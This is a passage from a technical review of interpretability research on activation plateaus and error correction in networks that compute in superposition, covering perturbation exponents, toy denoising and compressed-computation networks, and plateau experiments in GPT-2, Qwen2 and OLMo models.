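$$\sum_i w_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{v})^2 = \mathbf{v}^{T} A\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad A = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \mathbf{d}_i^{T}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. This is a quadratic form, and everything about it is contained in the matrix $A$, which has only $d$ rows and columns. However many features went into it, $A$ has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, each of which gives the response along one of $d$ perpendicular axes. The response in any other direction is a weighted average of these eigenvalues. A quadratic form therefore can't single out 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions.

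In fact it has only one peak. Turning any other direction towards the axis with the largest eigenvalue never lowers the response.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pointed out that the same problem arises without superposition. Suppose two features are at right angles and have weights of 4 and 1. A mixture with components of 0.8 and 0.6 gives a response of 0.64 × 4 + 0.36 × 1, or 2.92, which is almost three times the response along the second feature. If the weights are equal, all directions are equally sensitive. In both cases, at least one feature is no more sensitive than some mixture of the two.

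An exponent above 2 changes this. If a perturbation along one feature is tilted by a small angle $\varphi$ towards another feature at right angles to it, and the two features have equal weights, their contributions add up to $\cos^p\varphi + \sin^p\varphi$. This sum is always 1 for $p = 2$, but for $p = 4$ a tilt of 10 degrees lowers it by 6%, because the first feature's contribution falls by much more than the second's rises. Heimersheim and Mendel had conjectured that features might be local peaks of sensitivity, so that adding a little of any other direction would always make a perturbation less effective.

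But an exponent above 2 does not always make feature directions the most sensitive. In the table, the top axis is still more sensitive than the features at an exponent of 2.3. In the tightly packed plane, the sum of cubes is 1.25 along a feature and 1.30 at right angles to it, so an exponent of 3 makes the features the least sensitive directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim claim only that an exponent above 2 is necessary for error correction that privileges feature directions.

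### Why the perturbation must have a finite size

In any smooth network, whether or not it corrects errors, the squared L2 distance and KL divergence caused by a tiny perturbation grow quadratically with its size. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of a late activation with respect to the perturbed one, a tiny perturbation $\mathbf{v}$ changes the late activation by $J\mathbf{v}$, so the squared L2 distance is $\mathbf{v}^{T}J^{T}J\mathbf{v}$. KL divergence is also quadratic because it is zero without a perturbation and never negative, so its first derivative there is zero. In a network built from ReLUs, the late activation changes exactly linearly until the perturbation switches some neuron on or off.

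An ordinary sensitivity analysis, which takes derivatives at the original activation, would therefore miss the predicted effect. Suppose that a network suppresses interference well but not perfectly, and that its response is

$$R = 0.01 \sum_i r_i^2 + \sum_i r_i^4$$

where $r_i$ is the change in read-off $i$. At length 0.1, the first term dominates, and the response along a feature is only 6% larger than in a random direction. At length 1 it is more than three times as large. In the limit of very small perturbations, the difference would be 3%, the same as for pure squares.

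Finlayson and colleagues found a similar dependence on distance when they compared natural activations with synthetic ones that had the same mean and covariance. They could not tell the two kinds apart by how fast the output changed at the activation itself, but they could by following a longer path from one activation to another. The output went through a stretch of rapid change between two natural activations, but generally not between two synthetic ones.

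Very large perturbations are no better for this purpose, because they can move the activation far outside its normal range. The useful sizes are near the end of the plateau, so experiments measure how large a perturbation must be to leave the plateau instead of measuring a slope.

### Mixing two directions

Comparing a candidate feature with a random direction cannot show whether a quadratic form is enough, because a quadratic form can also make some directions far more sensitive than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore compared two candidate directions with mixtures of the two. They modelled the response as

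$$R(\mathbf{v}) = F\!\left(\sum_i w_i\,|\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}|^p\right)$$

where $F$ can be any function that increases with the sum. The plateau ends when the sum reaches a fixed level. The exponent $p$ describes how contributions from different directions combine.

Consider perturbations in the plane of two perpendicular directions, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the plateau-breaking sizes along each of them alone. These two measurements fix the weights. If the other features contribute little, a mixture at an angle $\varphi$ from the first direction breaks the plateau at the size $a$ for which

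$$\left(\frac{a\cos\varphi}{a_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{a\sin\varphi}{a_2}\right)^p = 1$$

This is the equation of a superellipse. If each axis is in units of its own plateau-breaking size, the curve is a circle for $p = 2$, bulges towards the corners as $p$ increases, and becomes a square as $p$ goes to infinity. In that limit, each direction has its own independent threshold, and the plateau ends as soon as the perturbation crosses either one. For rotations, $a$ is proportional to the sine of the angle.

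Because of the scaling, $p$ measures only whether the two directions are more sensitive than their mixtures, and does not depend on how sensitive the directions themselves are.

For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, each receives $a/\sqrt{2}$, and the equation becomes

$$2\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{2}\,a_1}\right)^p = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = 2^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}}\,a_1$$

| Exponent $p$ | Extra length an even mixture needs |
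|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 2.3 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 3.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 19% |
| No upper limit | 41% |

These differences are small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured an exponent of about 2.3 for contrastive directions. If the plateau ends at 20 degrees along each direction alone, that exponent would move the end to 21 degrees for the even mixture. Detecting a one-degree shift requires many pairs of directions and a fine scan of angles.

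The formula can be checked against a small network with 8,192 known features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that the network's plateau ended at about 4.1 and 4.3 along two features and at 4.70 for their even mixture, and they fitted an exponent of 2.91. With that exponent, the formula also gives about 4.7 for the mixture. But with equal weights on all 8,192 features, the same response model would require a random perturbation to be about 3.5 times as long as one along a feature, while the ratio in the network was only 1.4. The exponent is best understood as describing how two directions combine, and it doesn't determine how features compare with random directions.

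The assumption that other features contribute little can also fail. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim justify it by noting that features are nearly perpendicular and that their fitted curves match the data well. But many tiny contributions can add up, as they do in the table of sums above. If there were 24,576 equally weighted features and the true exponent were 3.1, the other features would together contribute more than the one being tested. Because they would contribute almost equally to the pure directions and the mixtures, they would dilute the difference between the two, and the fitted exponent would be only about 2.3.

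The fitted exponent could also exceed 2 in a quadratic response if two directions partly cancel each other's effects in later layers. Their sum would then break the plateau later than either direction alone, as it would with $p$ above 2, and their difference would break it sooner. A cancellation of about 9% would look like an exponent of 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mixed their directions only with positive weights, so a single pair cannot rule this out. Across many unrelated pairs, these effects should mostly average out, as long as reinforcement is as common as cancellation. Testing each pair's difference as well as its sum would show directly whether cancellation is responsible, because privileged directions would be more sensitive than both the sum and the difference.

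## Evidence from small networks whose features are known

In small networks trained on synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the features, so there is no need to guess their directions. Researchers have used such networks to test whether thresholds make feature directions more sensitive when features share neurons, and whether training leads to computation in superposition.

### A network that only removes noise

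The most direct test case is a network that has no task except error correction. Its input is a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with one entry per feature. Two entries are 1 and the rest are 0, but every entry also contains some random noise, and the network has to return the clean vector. In between is a hidden layer with fewer neurons than there are features, so the features must share neurons:

$$\mathbf{y} = D\,\phi(E\mathbf{x}), \qquad \phi(z) = \tanh^3(z)$$

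With $d$ features and $H$ neurons, the encoder $E$ is an $H \times d$ matrix and the decoder $D$ is a $d \times H$ matrix, both without biases. The function tanh³ is rare in practice, but it makes the network easier to analyse. It is nearly flat around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, like a smooth version of the staircase in the error-correction layer of Hänni and colleagues. It turns 0.25 into 0.015, 1 into 0.44 and 2 into 0.90.

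Ordinary squared error would be a poor training objective here. Suppose there are 8,192 features. A network that always outputs zero has a total squared error of only 2, one for each active feature. A network that gets both active features right but is off by 0.1 on each of the others has an error of 82. To do better than the network that always outputs zero, its typical error on the inactive features must be below 0.016. The training objective therefore must give extra weight to errors on active features.

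A researcher who co-wrote Hänni and colleagues' paper trained such networks with collaborators and described the results informally in January 2026. When neurons outnumbered features, the weights converged to just five values, and each neuron served at most one feature. With 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons, the weights still formed clusters. Most encoder weights were close to zero, and the rest had magnitudes somewhat above 1. But which features connected to which neurons looked random, and randomly chosen connections explained the trained solutions well. With a more common activation function and loss, the weights also clustered, but in a more complicated pattern.

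Hänni and colleagues' error-correction layer also uses random sparse connections, so training can at least produce weights of that general kind. However, these experiments examined the weights and did not measure how the networks respond to perturbations.

### Perturbing along a known feature

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the same architecture to check their perturbation method, but they set each encoder weight at random to 0, 1 or −1 instead of training it. They used the transposed encoder as the decoder, then fitted two numbers, a gain applied before tanh³ and a scale applied after it. Their three networks each had 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features.

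They started from a noiseless input with two active features and pushed it along inactive ones, trying lengths up to 25. They counted the plateau as broken once the output had moved half as far as it ever did along a reference feature. In the network with 8,192 features, the results were:

| Direction of the push | Plateau-breaking size |
|---|---|
| One feature | 4.1 to 4.3 |
| Even mixture of two features | 4.70 |
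| Random direction (median response of ten) | 5.93 |

The order is as predicted. The mixture's size matches the superellipse formula for the fitted exponent $p = 2.91$, whereas an exponent of 2 would give a size of 4.20.

Across 80 pairs of features in each network, the median exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest in the network with the most features per neuron. When the researchers tilted the directions away from the true features, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 at a cosine similarity of about 0.8, or a tilt of 37 degrees. For random directions it was 2, as expected in almost any network, because a mixture of two random directions is another random direction.

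The tilting experiment matters for language models because their candidate directions are unlikely to match the true features exactly. A measured exponent of 2.3 could come from misaligned directions when the true value is above 3, or equally from well-aligned directions in a network with weaker thresholds. The experiment tilted the directions towards random ones, whereas a contrastive direction that misses its feature may well contain other, related features.

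### What the exponent and the gap depend on

A high exponent can arise without superposition. If each feature had its own tanh³ neuron and the plateau ended at half the maximum response, an even mixture of two features would need to be about 15% longer than a push along either one to leave the plateau. This gives an exponent of about 3.4, the top of the range in the test. A much lower threshold would raise the exponent towards 6, because tanh³ is cubic near zero and the distance measure squares it.

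Sharing neurons lowers the exponent slightly because some neurons receive both pushes. This may explain why the exponent rose with the number of features. The best encoder had nonzero values for 7.5% of its weights in the network with the most features and 15% in the network with the fewest, where any two features therefore shared a larger fraction of their neurons. The test confirms that the method can detect thresholds that line up with known directions. A network that computes in superposition should have such thresholds, but a network that doesn't could have them too.

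Feature and random directions differ by a factor of only about 1.4, far less than ideal thresholds would produce. If the network applied a separate hard threshold to each of its 8,192 inputs, a random perturbation would have to be about 25 times as long as one along a feature to have the same effect. If the network first compressed the inputs into 1,024 dimensions and then applied a threshold to each feature's readout, the factor would still be about 9.

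The gap is small because tanh³ acts on neurons, each of which is used by about 820 features. A push of length 1 along a feature changes the inputs of only about 102 neurons, each by 1. An equally long random push changes the inputs of all 1,024 neurons, typically by 0.32. The squares of these changes add up to about 102 in both cases. The nonlinearity suppresses the random push more because its effect is spread over more neurons, but 0.32 is not very small compared with 1, and some neurons' inputs change by two or three times 0.32. A rough calculation from these figures alone puts the end of the random plateau at about 6, close to the measured 5.93.

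The size of the gap depends little on whether features overlap in the perturbed vector itself, as a language model's features are supposed to. In this test they don't, because the perturbed vector has a separate coordinate for each feature, and superposition begins only in the hidden layer. But the network's first step is linear, so pushing the input along a feature has the same effect as pushing the hidden layer's inputs along the matching column of $E$. These columns overlap, since there are 8,192 of them in 1,024 dimensions.

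The width of the plateau is a more serious problem. Active features in this network have a strength of 1, but the plateau extends beyond 4 along a feature direction. Since tanh³ reaches half its maximum at 1.08, the fitted gain must be about 0.25. At that gain, switching on a third feature at its normal strength would move the output only about 3% of the way to the threshold. The plateau would therefore suppress a real feature almost as much as it suppresses interference.

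This happens because the researchers fitted the gain to noisy inputs but ran the perturbation test without noise. The noise on each input entry has a standard deviation of 0.17. A neuron adds up about 820 entries, so its total noise has a standard deviation of about 5, while an active feature contributes a signal of 1. The noise moves neurons out of the flat part of tanh³, which makes their average response to a feature about seven times as strong as in the noiseless test.

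The network is also a weak denoiser. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2, which is nearly the same as the output ratio calculated from their settings. The input ratio is almost 6. Because the output is noisier than the input at this noise level, the network would not meet Hänni and colleagues' definition of error correction, which requires the error to shrink. The network does flatten small changes to a clean input, which is all the perturbation test measures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact exponents because the network has two layers, binary features and an unusual activation function.

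### The dispute over compressed computation

Networks with random weights cannot show what training produces. For a time, the main trained example was a network that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They trained it to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. One simple solution is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained network did better, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. The researchers called this compressed computation. They already suspected it might differ from computation in superposition, because the solutions seemed to depend less on sparsity than expected.

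Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to an accident in the design. The network embedded its 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them straight to the output. The directions were nearly but not exactly perpendicular, so a little of every input leaked into the others' outputs. The network was therefore in effect learning the target

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j$$

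where the matrix $M$ describes the leakage. Without it, the network did no better than the simple solution, which has an average error of 0.083 per feature. With more leakage its advantage grew, up to a point. When the researchers took a network trained with leakage and continued training it on clean targets, its error immediately went back to the level of the simple solution. The 50 neurons had mostly aligned themselves with the 50 strongest directions of the leakage.

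A change to the training loss gave a different result. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors. Training on squared error still led to the simple solution, which handles half the inputs perfectly and ignores the other half. With the fourth power, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. The simple solution was about 28 times worse on the fourth-power loss. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. This training-loss exponent is unrelated to the $p$ of the perturbation tests.

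The trained network gave each input a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that activate when the input is positive. Each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. To test whether the codewords identify the features, the researchers moved one feature's neuron values onto another's codeword. The network's strongest output was then always the second feature. Artificial codes with random, evenly spread connections and little overlap worked almost as well as the learned one.

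This is much better evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but the network has only a weak form of error correction. An active input at full strength lowers the totals of neurons outside its codeword by about 0.02, which would cancel another input of up to about 0.06. Otherwise, the network limits interference by shrinking all its outputs to about 81% of their correct values. Unlike a threshold, this reduces false signals and true ones by the same proportion.

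*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* found the same dependence on the loss in 400 small networks. Under squared error, interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum, and a linear read-off with a threshold was guaranteed to be correct for at most one active feature. Under fourth-power error, interference was within 0.02% of the minimum, and the read-off was guaranteed to be correct for up to about 4 active features in the narrowest networks and about 10 in the widest. Random codes came just as close to the minimum. Trained codes guaranteed correct answers for more active features than random codes did, but this advantage shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks got wider.

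### Clean-up, averaging and cancellation

Language models are usually trained on the probability they give to the correct next token, not on squared error or its fourth power. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) used a related objective, the KL divergence, to train a network with one hidden layer and many more tokens than dimensions. The network received a sum of several token vectors, each scaled by a random positive amount, and had to give those tokens equal probability and all others none.

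This network also learned a sparse code, with a random-looking set of neurons for each token. Before the hidden layer, the values at the active positions varied widely because the tokens had different strengths and some of their codes overlapped. After the hidden layer, these values fell into a narrow range. The output was usually almost exactly right. In rare cases, the active tokens together covered the whole code of an absent token, which then received about the same probability as the tokens that were present.

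Of the trained examples here, this comes closest to a learned error-correction step. It removes variation in strength, which is irrelevant to the task, and keeps the information about which tokens are present. The network trained on the fourth power could not move values to a fixed level in this way, because its output had to reflect the strength of each input. If many features in language models carry information in their strength, thresholds that turn them into 0 or 1 would destroy some of it. Gibson's account of the mechanism does not explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal, and Gibson did not compare perturbations along token directions with random ones.

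Other small networks computed their outputs without any such clean-up. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, typically with 1,000 neurons and three inputs active at a time. Each neuron had positive weights for some inputs and negative weights for the rest. For any two inputs, a final linear layer can recover the AND by adding the outputs of neurons whose weights for those inputs have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of neurons whose weights have opposite signs.

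The other active inputs add noise to every neuron, but the final layer averages over so many neurons that most of the noise cancels. The network used this dense solution even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron. Averaging reduces noise without a threshold, and a small change to one input immediately changes the output of many neurons, so there is no reason to expect a plateau. The inputs were also not in superposition, so this network did not have to remove interference from them.

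A network can also avoid the problem by finding a shortcut. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a network with six neurons that learned to recognise the names of eight famous athletes. Some of its neurons each provided evidence for several valid names, as in a superposition scheme. Others formed pairs that assigned opposite scores to each athlete's first and last names. The scores cancel for a valid name, but an invalid combination leaves a remainder that activates one neuron of the pair. Two neurons can do this for any number of names, as long as no first or last name occurs twice.

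The cancelling neurons would be sensitive to small perturbations, the opposite of a plateau. A valid name puts both neurons exactly at the point where a ReLU switches on, so even a tiny change to the total score activates one of them. They also output only whether a name is valid, so a later layer could not use them to identify the athlete.

All the trained networks described here have a single hidden layer, so errors have little chance to build up. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether superposition would still arise in networks with several layers and bottlenecks, and whether anything like the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues would appear. A trained network with several layers, bottlenecks and known features would allow a much stricter test, because experimenters could perturb an intermediate vector where features already overlap and later layers still have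 to use them.

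## Evidence from real activations: small perturbations are absorbed

Researchers don't need to know any of a model's features to test the prediction that its real activations lie on plateaus. Since 2024, several groups have looked for these plateaus and found them in nearly every model they tried, but the cause is much less clear.

### Plateaus around real but not synthetic activations

Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed GPT-2 small's activations just before the second of its 12 layers and measured the resulting KL divergence and L2 distance at the end of the model.

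A weak response could mean that the perturbations were too small to matter, so Heimersheim and Mendel applied the same random perturbations to real activations and to synthetic ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The 40-degree plateau appeared only around real activations, while the KL divergence started to rise immediately around synthetic ones.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) examines activations at the same point in the same model and reports a typical length of about 56. A 40-degree rotation therefore moves an activation by about 38, while two activations from unrelated texts are typically only 40 to 50 apart.

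Part of the flatness comes from measuring the effect with KL divergence, which grows quadratically at small distances. When Giglemiani and colleagues perturbed activations right at the end of the model, where no layers remained to absorb the perturbation, the KL divergence still stayed low at first and then rose steeply.

The L2 distance does not have this problem, and it shows that the plateaus are not completely flat. It rises linearly from the start, with a slope that varies from case to case, and only later jumps. For perturbations towards random points, the slope stayed within 10% of its initial value up to an average length of about 15, and the steepest rise came at about 26. Small perturbations therefore have some effect, but much less per unit of length than larger ones. The difference between real and synthetic starting points also appears in this measure.

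Heimersheim and Mendel warned that their result might only mean that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". A synthetic activation with the right mean and covariance can still be unlike any activation the model computes from text.

The contrast also appears in models other than GPT-2. Finlayson and colleagues found stretches of rapid change, or barriers, between natural activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. In every model, a randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair at least 94% of the time.

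But the synthetic activations in these models also lay in regions of slow change. Two synthetic activations generally shared one region, whereas natural activations had separate ones. This difference appeared only over several layers, and a single layer affected both kinds in much the same way. The contrast was milder than in GPT-2, where synthetic activations seemed to have no plateau.

### Stable regions between prompts

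Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, also moved from one real activation to another, but along a straight line. They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, A and B. Then they ran the model on prompt A with this activation replaced by

$$\mathbf{x}(\alpha) = \mathbf{x}_A + \alpha\,(\mathbf{x}_B - \mathbf{x}_A)$$

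for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At each step they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved, as a fraction of the distance at $\alpha = 1$. A model that responded in proportion to the change would give a straight line.

In one example, prompt A was "The house at the end of the street was very" and prompt B was the same except that it ended with "in" instead of "very". Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, predicted "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. Along the path, its output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The scores of the two predictions followed the same pattern. Janiak and colleagues called the areas on either side of the jump "stable regions".

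Two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave an almost straight line. The researchers concluded that similar prompts share a region and that the regions correspond to distinctions in meaning.

The straight line is weak evidence for this. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and dividing by the final distance hides how much the output changed. In a larger comparison of randomly paired book excerpts, the pairs with the straightest curves consistently ended in the same token, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different ones. Two excerpts that both end in "the" may have nothing else in common. After only one layer, an activation probably still reflects mainly its own token, so the regions may separate words more than meanings. The "mist" and "dust" example suggests meaning has some role, but the researchers chose only three similar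 and three dissimilar pairs by hand, and the difference between the two groups was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

The effects of training are clearer. Janiak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of unrelated excerpts to compare OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including the OLMo models at several stages of training. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, so the transformer architecture doesn't produce plateaus by itself. The jumps became sharper during training, and stopped sharpening earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion one. Larger models also had sharper jumps, perhaps partly because of depth, since the larger OLMo model has 32 layers and the smaller one has 16.

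The researchers also took a flat slice through three activations of OLMo-7B and coloured each point by which of the three activations' outputs its own output resembled. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. Later, the slice divided into areas of solid colour with increasingly sharp borders, and in some slices a region seemed to split in two. A reply to the paper's forum version suggested that outputs within a region become more alike, which could be a form of error correction, and that regions also split as the model learns finer distinctions. Both processes would make the average curve sharper, so the sharpening alone is not evidence of better error correction.

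Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. This exception may depend on the Gemma version or the measure, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and used them for most of their experiments.

### Stable regions and linear pieces

Stable regions might just be polytopes, the many small pieces of input space within which a ReLU network is exactly linear. Crossing from one polytope to another switches some neuron on or off. If each stable region were a single polytope, a plateau would not be evidence of error correction.

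To test this, Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between the two ends of a path. The layer has 4,864 of these gates, which act similarly to ReLUs. Hundreds or thousands typically changed sign, although the path seemed to cross only one border between stable regions. The researchers concluded that stable regions are much larger than polytopes.

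The count shows that a border involves far more than one neuron. It is less informative about how many polytopes a single region contains, because it was made in the last layer. If earlier layers have already created a plateau, the last layer's input changes mostly at the jump, so most of its gates probably switch there too.

### Where plateaus form

Lawrence Chan objected to Heimersheim and Mendel's interpretation, arguing that any well-trained model should be stable around real activations. Heimersheim replied that this doesn't explain how a model achieves its stability. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, looked for the mechanism in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers.

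They used pairs of prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and gradually changed the last token's activation from one prompt's to the other's. At each later layer, they computed the relative distance

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_A\|}{\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_A\| + \|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_B\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation at that layer, and $\mathbf{x}_A$ and $\mathbf{x}_B$ are the activations from the two undisturbed runs. The value is 0 at prompt A and 1 at prompt B.

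The plateaus formed gradually, with each layer making them slightly flatter and the jump between them slightly sharper. When the researchers held the number of layers between the change and the measurement constant, they still found plateaus late in the model, although early layers sharpened them more. Small effects like these compound quickly. If every layer reduced a perturbation by 10%, about 31% of it would remain after 11 layers and 2.5% after 35.

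To find which component was responsible for the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze parts of the model. They averaged each attention layer's output over the whole series of steps, then used those averages at every step. This had little effect on the plateaus, but they disappeared when the MLP layers were frozen in the same way.

Attention contributed little to the plateaus in these examples, though it could have caused them through softmax, the function that converts attention scores into weights that add up to 1. If one score is far below the others, its weight stays close to 0, and if it is far above them, its weight stays close to 1. A gradual change in one score can therefore produce two plateaus with a jump between them.

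LayerNorm, the operation that rescales each layer's input, was another possible cause of the plateaus. Activations tend to be shorter near the jump, so a change of a given size turns them further there, and rescaling then amplifies the change. But a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus. Its creators had removed LayerNorm from a trained model and then trained it further, so the MLP layers might have taken over LayerNorm's role. A model trained without LayerNorm from the start would be a cleaner test.

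Shinkle and Heimersheim calculated the matrix of derivatives of each MLP layer's output with respect to its input. The matrix's overall size peaked where the jump occurred. They also counted how many MLP neurons' outputs changed sign per unit of distance the input moved. This number rose moderately at the jump in most layers and stayed level elsewhere. It also stayed level for a pair of prompts without plateaus.

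This evidence fits the threshold account fairly well. MLP neurons are the natural place for thresholds, and a threshold should make a layer sensitive near it and insensitive farther away on either side. But moving from "big" to "in" changes many features at once, so we can't link the jump to any particular feature's threshold. The overall size of the derivative matrix also combines all input directions, including many unrelated to the path. In addition, the examples come from a single model.

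The plateaus could serve a purpose other than removing interference. A commenter on the forum version of Janiak and colleagues' paper guessed that MLP layers pull activations together because different prompts often have to lead to the same concept. For example, a description of a German physicist with wild hair and a question about general relativity should both lead to Albert Einstein. A network would need this ability even if its features never overlapped.

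### Whether the perturbation disappears

A plateau in the output doesn't necessarily mean that the model has removed the perturbation. Suppose the perturbed and undisturbed activations differ by $\mathbf{v}$, and let $g(\mathbf{x})$ be what the next layer adds to the residual stream. After that layer, the difference is

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} + g(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v}) - g(\mathbf{x})$$

If the perturbation $\mathbf{v}$ is too small to cross any of the layer's thresholds, $g(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v})$ equals $g(\mathbf{x})$, and $\mathbf{v}$ passes through unchanged. A threshold in a transformer keeps a perturbation from spreading to other features but does not remove it from the residual stream. In the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues, the noise disappears because each layer's output replaces its input. A transformer layer could remove the perturbation only by adding a vector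 that points in the opposite direction.

Even if later layers don't remove a perturbation, it can matter less as they add more to the residual stream. The relative distance in Shinkle and Heimersheim's experiments also falls near prompt A if the model moves the two unperturbed activations further apart. The sensitivity peaks at the jump suggest that this stretching is a large part of the explanation, and Finlayson and colleagues similarly describe the finding as an expansion of the space between tokens.

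There is also some evidence that later layers remove perturbations. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers added a vector to a model's residual stream and followed it through the later layers. The perturbation's projection onto its original direction shrank exponentially. The projection is an absolute length, so growth in the rest of the stream can't explain the decrease. However, some of the perturbation may have moved into other directions rather than being removed.

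Finlayson and colleagues found a related effect in synthetic activations. Natural activations usually grow somewhat longer with each layer, but synthetic ones became shorter in many layers. A layer can shorten an activation only by adding a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth rate moved closer to that of natural ones. The researchers interpreted this as the model moving them towards more natural regions.

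Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's additions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. So transformers can learn to subtract from the stream, although these layers were correcting the model's own additions, not perturbations added by an experimenter.

However, *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked small perturbations around a single token and found that they grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size in the middle of the model and shrank only in the last layers. A plateau can still appear if the differences between unrelated activations grow even faster. But this pattern does not look like the result of a mechanism that removes noise at every step, and a hard threshold would not produce the early growth.

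### Activations built from SAE directions

If a separate threshold protects each feature, any activation made of a few true features at normal strengths should have a plateau, even if those features never occur together in real text, because each inactive feature would still be below its threshold. Giglemiani and colleagues came close to testing this by building synthetic activations from SAE directions in GPT-2 small.

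They started from a real activation, used an SAE to find its active directions, and replaced those directions with others while keeping the list of strengths. They chose the replacements in three ways:

- **Random:** any SAE directions.
- **Matched frequency:** for each original direction, one of the ten that are active about equally often.
- **Matched overlap:** a new strongest direction of similar frequency to the old one, plus weaker directions that overlap with it as much as the original ones overlapped with the old one.

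The researchers first tested whether these activations work like real ones as targets. They moved real activations towards each kind of target and recorded where the L2 distance at the last layer rose most steeply. They did this once with steps of fixed length and once with steps that each covered 1% of the way to the target.

| Target | Length at the steepest rise | Share of the way to the target |
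|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| SAE directions, matched overlap | 21.7 | 56% |
| SAE directions, matched frequency | 24.9 | 57% |
| SAE directions, random | 25.7 | 55% |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 26.2 | 65% |

With steps of fixed length, only the matched-overlap activations gave results close to those of real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that a real activation is more than a "bag" of SAE directions and that the relationships between the directions matter. But the second column gives this little support. Once the distance to the target no longer matters, all three kinds of synthetic activation give similar results, and the random selection is slightly closer to real activations than the other two. Matching the overlaps seems to have helped mainly because it placed the targets at a more realistic distance.

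The second test is more relevant to thresholds. The researchers started from each kind of activation, moved towards random points, and recorded when the L2 distance passed 20. Real activations could be moved farthest before this happened. The matched-overlap activations could be moved no farther than random points with the right mean and covariance, and the matched-frequency ones less far. Plateaus remained when the researchers replaced real activations with the SAE's reconstructions of them, so the SAE itself did not cause the difference. Plateaus therefore depend on which SAE directions are combined, since similar-looking combinations of other directions lack them.

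This is evidence against the idea of separate thresholds, but it doesn't refute it. SAE directions may not be the model's features. If one true feature is spread over several overlapping SAE directions, replacing each of them separately would destroy the feature. The active directions in a real activation do overlap a lot. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.29, while 0.036 is typical for random directions in 768 dimensions. The procedure also gave each new direction the strength of an old one, which may be abnormal for the new direction. Even the matched-overlap activations did not closely reproduce the overlaps in real activations.

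Alternatively, the plateau may depend on the whole combination of features. A model has to behave sensibly for the combinations that occur in its training data, and training might make it stable around those and not others. Plateaus would then reflect learned robustness to familiar inputs, with no direct connection to the thresholds of individual features.

The strengths of the SAE directions also make a simple threshold difficult. Real activations with a good reconstruction had about 21 active directions on average, fewer than the 100 that Heimersheim and Mendel assumed. The strongest direction made up about 49% of the total strength and the second about 10%. If the other 19 shared the rest equally, each would be about 4% as strong as the strongest. If the directions were random, the strongest alone would cause interference of about 3.6% of its own strength on a typical read-off. A single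 threshold high enough to remove this interference would also remove many of the weaker features. GPT-2 would need different thresholds for different features, or read-offs that avoid the strongest direction, or it might not use the weaker SAE directions.

A more gradual version of the experiment could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could replace the SAE directions of a real activation one at a time, at strengths normal for each new direction, and record when the plateau disappears. If the plateau survived most replacements, that would favour separate thresholds. If it disappeared as soon as the combination became unusual, it would more likely be a property of the activation as a whole.

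## Evidence from comparing directions in GPT-2, and the choice of random baseline

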